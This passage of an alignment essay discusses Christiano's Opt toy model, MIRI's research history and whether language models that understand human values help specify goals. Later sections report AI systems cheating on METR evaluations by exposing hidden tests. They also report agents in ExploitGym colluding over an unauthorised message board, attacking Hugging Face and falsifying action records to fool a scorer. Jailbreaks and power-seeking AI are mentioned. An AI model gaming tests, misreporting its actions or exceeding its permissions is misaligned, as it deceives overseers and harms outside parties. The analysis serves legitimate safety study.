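Christiano's toy model keeps a simple, powerful optimiser but makes efficiency part of the problem. It supposes that the designer has a magic box called Opt. The designer gives it any program U that assigns a score to each string of *n* bits, and Opt returns the string with the highest score:

Opt(U) = arg max(*x*) U(*x*)

Opt takes only *n* times as much computation as running U once. For 100-bit strings, that is as much computation as 100 runs of U, while trying every string would take about 10^30 runs.

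The designer can easily use Opt to build a dangerous AI:

1. Collect data from many sensors, including one that reports a reward.
2. Use Opt to find a program M that predicts the data well.
3. Use Opt to find a policy π that earns a high reward when it interacts with M.

An AI built this way may seize power to secure its reward. The challenge is to build one that is just as good at gaining influence, but uses it to give people security and time to reflect, and keeps following their instructions. It can use more computation than the dangerous AI, but only by a constant factor, and ideally the difference would become negligible as the models grew. A safe but very slow AI therefore doesn't count as a solution.

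This condition makes it hard to use iterated amplification, a method in which copies of the current AI help to supervise the training of the next. The dangerous AI needs only two calls to Opt, and a long series of AIs would need many. The cost might be acceptable if each policy were half the length of the next. The total would then be roughly

*n* + *n*/2 + *n*/4 + … = 2*n*

or twice the cost of the last policy alone. Christiano thought it more likely that a solution would avoid amplification altogether. He hoped to use Opt to find a second policy that answers questions using everything π knows, so that people could ask it what to do. That would take an objective that rewards honest answers, and an argument that such a policy needs to be only slightly more complicated than π. He had neither.

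Opt could also help check a policy. Given a test for bad behaviour, it can look for an input on which the policy fails. If it finds one, the designer doesn't run the policy, so at worst the system does nothing. But Opt can't search directly for a policy that passes on every input, because U would then have to call Opt. One reader doubted that anyone could write the test as a program. Christiano replied that a designer who couldn't tell whether an AI was behaving badly on a particular input would also have trouble giving it the right goal.

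Christiano would also welcome a proof that no solution exists, since it would show what a solution to harder cases must look like. Dai doubted that there would always be a clear argument. Cryptographers usually can't prove that a code is unbreakable, so they rely on the fact that many clever people have failed to break it. Failure to design a fast, secure code is even weaker evidence that none exists. The same caution applies to version B, because MIRI had only three researchers when it described its approach in 2015. Their failure to find an unbounded solution was poor evidence that there wasn't one.

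The toy model is a better guide to practice than version B because it rules out hopelessly slow solutions. It is still unrealistic, because developers train AI systems through many small improvements rather than by finding a perfect maximum in one step. Christiano thought these small steps would probably be easier to align, so an impossibility proof for Opt would be only "slightly bad news" for real systems. A failure to match a version of Opt that tries every string would have worried him more, because the designer could look inside that search and change it. The model is less useful for studying value specification, because it doesn't require specifying the human utility function, and a proposal that specifies what people want well can still fail because it needs too much computation.

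### What MIRI later said

MIRI made this kind of theory its main focus in 2013, under the name Agent Foundations. In 2017 it moved to more engineering-heavy research, which looked for practical foundations for AI that wouldn't depend on the usual training methods. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this later project, one he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". He was not referring to the earlier unbounded analysis. He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

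Theoretical work continued alongside that project. MIRI named two frameworks as its most interesting public research of 2020. AIXI assumes a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment, and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop that assumption. Infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose list of hypotheses may not include the truth. Both are meant to replace unrealistic assumptions in older models of ideal agents.

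MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy were now its top priority, because it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave to continue its work independently. One reader asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring the research, since the benefit of pausing AI development is the extra time to solve such problems.

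None of this refutes the relaxation argument. Soares's main complaint in 2020 was that progress was too slow for a field with a deadline, and theorists can be right about where a difficulty lies but still fail to remove it in time. His complaint does weaken a hope in MIRI's 2015 essay, which argued that people have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades before anyone needs them, since that record is little help if the field doesn't have decades left.

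## Do language models that understand human values change the answer?

Much of the debate about specifying human values took place before 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. A language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing, and its developers then train it to give helpful answers. If a user asks GPT-4 how to get his mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main, though nobody had to write a rule against that. The designer in version B might therefore hope to use such a model as the human utility function, or to extract one from it.

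### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had brought us close to a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. He expected later models to handle more than text, so that a program could use a model's ratings of outcomes as its value function.

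The argument depends on people being able to read the answers. An AI that understood human values perfectly but lied about them or said nothing would be no use to a programmer. Barnett claimed that MIRI's researchers had predicted difficulty both in specifying a good enough function and in getting an AI to maximise it. Since specifying the function now looked easier, he thought they should be more optimistic about alignment as a whole. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected an advanced AI to misunderstand them.

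Barnett argued that the early essays set no higher standard than an average person's judgment, in answer to the possible objection that this standard is too low. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is about the judgments of the person making the wish, not those of an idealised version of that person. Barnett also quoted a later essay in which Yudkowsky says he is asking only for an AI that almost certainly won't kill everyone, not for one with exactly human values.

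### Knowing what people value and caring about it

In a comment under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. His concern, as in his note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, was the AI's preferences, and he thinks it is much harder to get human values into those than into its predictions. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be needed but don't remove the obstacle to building one.

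Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, argued that the right preferences should be harder to instil in an AI than accurate beliefs. When an AI has false beliefs, he wrote, reality "bites back". Poor reasoning about chemistry leads to failed predictions and will probably cause mistakes in economics too, so training for accuracy improves many beliefs at once. Wrong preferences needn't cause any failures. In his example, a developer wants an AI that maximises diamond, but the AI acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, along with the belief that making diamond is the best way to do that. It behaves in training exactly as the intended AI would, so training doesn't select against the wrong goal.

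One reader objected that developers decide what training rewards. If half the examples reward decent behaviour, training penalises bad conduct as much as false beliefs, and the corrections become more detailed as the AI improves. A model that has learned not to lie can later learn that it's fine to lie to Nazis. The objection seems right about behaviour that developers can see and judge, and it may explain why GPT-4 behaves as well as it does. It doesn't apply to the AI that wants digits of pi, because the developer sees nothing to correct in that AI's behaviour.

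Another commenter put the problem in terms of complexity. Once an AI has a good model of the world, its goal can be short because it only has to point to something in the model. But this shortens unwanted goals too. Suppose that human values take a million bits to describe from scratch and "get a high score from the trainers" takes 10,000. With a good model of the world, the figures might fall to 500 and 50. A training process that favoured simple goals as strongly as the universal prior does would still give the high-score goal 2^450 times as much weight. These numbers are made up, and real training may favour simplicity much less, but the example shows why a short description of human values isn't enough.

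Yudkowsky also doubted that human values were the right thing to extract. He would rather give an AI goals such as having little impact or accepting correction, and he thought the training data lacked these because people don't have such values. A reader replied that people write about these ideas, so a language model can learn them. That is a good answer about what the model knows, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's main point.

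### What the early texts say

The early texts give each side some support. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky divided genies into those that are weak or stupid, those that make any wish dangerous, and those that a person can trust to do whatever the person should have wished for. The solution was therefore a genie with the right goals rather than a better-worded wish, which fits his later account of the essay.

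As Barnett points out, Bensinger's 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* describes an AI that follows its utility function exactly, even long after it has become clever enough to see that its programmers wanted something else. The programmers can't fix this by telling it to become friendly once it understands friendliness, because someone first has to turn that instruction into code. So Bensinger is right that the essay expects the AI to understand people, and Barnett is right that it places the mistake in the specification.

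Nate Soares's writing for MIRI treats specification as a separate problem even more clearly. "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task", he wrote in 2016. In a 2017 talk he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He first blamed Mickey's objective for leaving out other things Mickey cared about. But MIRI's technical agenda had also warned that understanding the intended goal isn't enough, since people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

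Barnett is therefore right that MIRI presented specification as a hard problem in itself. Yudkowsky and Bensinger are also right that they never expected a superintelligence to be confused about what people want. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. He also thought MIRI should have said more about the difference between the goal developers choose and the goal an AI acquires. Barnett suggested that MIRI had thought specification was hard partly because it expected AI to understand language only when it was too late to use that ability for alignment. If so, language models have removed an obstacle, though not the one Yudkowsky considers most important.

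### What a language model gives the designer

A designer might want any of these from a language model:

- **A representation of human values:** enough information inside the model to predict people's judgments.
- **A usable function:** a way to get those judgments out and apply them to any outcome.
- **A function that survives optimisation:** one whose highest-scoring outcome is still good after an exhaustive search.

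GPT-4's answers are good evidence that a model can represent human values, at least for familiar situations. But this is the least useful of the three in version B, because Solomonoff induction could already predict people's answers, given enough data. Language models show that a finite program can predict them too.

Language models' answers also provide a utility function of a sort, since a program could call the model and ask what's good. One sceptic replied to Barnett that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short program, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Another reader thought this comparison unfair, because a person on the phone would be slow and lack the context for the decision, while a language model inside the AI could follow its whole train of thought. This is a good reply for real machines, but a hypercomputer could simulate a well-informed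 friend at any speed, so a language model has much less of an advantage there.

Arbital describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. GPT-4 works mainly with text, so the designer would also need a program that turns the arrangement of atoms into a description the model can judge. That program would have to identify the people among the atoms, which is the ontology identification problem again, and include everything that matters about them. If the description left out a hidden prison, even a model with perfect judgment would approve of the world that contained it.

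### A utility function fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried a more systematic way to extract a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and tested 23 language models. The method works like this:

1. Show the model two outcomes and ask which it prefers, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.
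2. Ask repeatedly, in both orders, and record how often each outcome wins.
3. Use the answers to choose the next pairs, since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs and asking about all of them would be expensive.
4. Find the utilities that best explain the choices.

Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

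P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

This worked better with larger models. The largest had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25%. Their utility for a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which suggests that the models represent something like them. But on open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time.

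A consistent utility function isn't necessarily the human one. To compare goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for *N* units of each good X:

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

If two goods have the same *a*, one unit of the first is worth exp((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*) units of the second. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States. The model also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. When asked directly, it may deny valuing people from one country more than those from another.

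This is a problem for Barnett's proposal, because two ways of questioning the same model can produce different functions. Direct questions might produce a function that values all nationalities equally, while forced choices might produce one that sacrifices nine extra people. The designer would need a reason to trust one over the other, and could rely on a function's agreement with their own views only in the cases they had thought to check.

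One weakness of the method is that it relies mainly on stated preferences about imaginary outcomes, so the model's answers have no consequences. Another is that the model can't say that it has no preference or that it rejects the question. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between the outcomes in every pair, because each outcome would win half the time across the two orderings. The fitted function would therefore look the same whether the model was indifferent, habitually picked the first option, or had the kind of incomplete preference that people have about freedom and security.

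The exchange rates may also make a weak preference look extreme. If *a* is 0.2 and the variances add up to 1, the model needs to choose the Japanese life over the American one only about 68% of the time to produce a ratio of ten to one. A logarithmic curve also implies that going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten million to a hundred million. An exhaustive search would apply that rule to numbers far larger than anyone had tested. These objections weaken the case for treating the exchange rates as a model's deepest values more than they weaken the finding that larger models choose more consistently.

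Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. They report that this reduced the model's political bias, including in new scenarios. So developers can change the utility function they extract, but they still have to choose what to change it to. If they use a simulated assembly, the quality of the target depends on how accurately the simulation represents real citizens.

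### Models that pursue the score

Evidence from 2026 bears more directly on whether models that know what people want will do it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating than with any other public model on the same set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

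| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement of the model's abilities. But they show how a score can differ from what it is meant to measure. The same attempts look far better when they are scored only on whether the tests pass than when they are also scored on whether the model solved the task as intended.

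METR notes that its prompts and task wording may affect how often a model cheats. Its evaluation focused on capabilities rather than alignment, and OpenAI had the right to review the post. However, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself acknowledges instances of cheating in the model's official documentation.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. Bensinger's example of the AI that wants digits of pi illustrates the same difficulty. A model with a wrong goal and a reason to conceal it would behave well in tests, just as a model with the right goal would.

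An incident in July 2026 shows more clearly what the models understood. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked.

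The agents had found a way to generate the flags within hours. But they believed the scorer would also check the records of their actions to see whether they had used the intended vulnerability, though OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check. They therefore looked for ways to swap the targets for easier ones, falsify the records or interfere with the scoring. In at least 96 records, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another.

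An agent has to know what a legitimate solution looks like to fake one. The agents also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. This is strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Bensinger's claim that an AI can understand what people want without pursuing it.

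It is weaker evidence that the agents were only maximising a score. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments so that the others could learn something, and many seemed inclined to help their "peers". The agents on the message board were also a small and unusual group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and those that looked for ways to cheat had usually received impossible exercises. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

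Barnett could also find some support in the incident. He claimed that language models can tell people which actions are bad, not that they will avoid those actions. The agents that called the attack unethical and then took part in it served people badly, but their judgment of the attack was accurate.

### Searching for the highest rating

A designer could try to use a model only as a judge, with a separate program searching for the outcome the model rates highest. The designer then doesn't rely on the model to pursue anything, but the search can select any outcome the model overrates. Suppose the model reads descriptions 1,000 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word, and there are 50,000 possible tokens. There are then about 10^4,699 possible descriptions. Even if the model badly overrates only one in 10^1,000 of them, that leaves about 10^3,699 overrated descriptions for the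 search to find, many of which might look like gibberish to a person.

Jailbreaks are a mild version of this problem. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, and people can find such prompts without a hypercomputer. One commenter under Barnett's post thought current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but that this might stop being true under much stronger optimisation. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make a model that resisted jailbreaks without extra filters on its input and output.

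We can't tell from the 2026 evidence how a model's ratings would hold up against an unlimited search. The agents had limited time and tools, and they were trying to fool a scorer in a badly isolated test environment, not a language model's judgment of whole futures. We also can't tell from the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* which of all possible outcomes would be rated highest. According to the theorems on proxies, the result depends on the size and type of the errors, which none of this work measures.

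Bensinger thinks even filling a cauldron is hard to specify for a powerful maximiser. If a full cauldron scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an AI that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise its expected score by adding water or locking everyone out of the room. A critic answered that developers already train AI systems to do small tasks without such side effects. The critic guessed that MIRI would expect such training to fail once the plans became too complicated for people to supervise. Both could be right, because training a system to do a task acceptably is different from searching for the plan that scores highest.

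The designer could use this difference by asking a language model for a sensible plan and carrying it out, without any search. Such a plan would probably be much safer than the highest-rated one. But it would be only as good as the model could make it, so the hypercomputer would add almost nothing.
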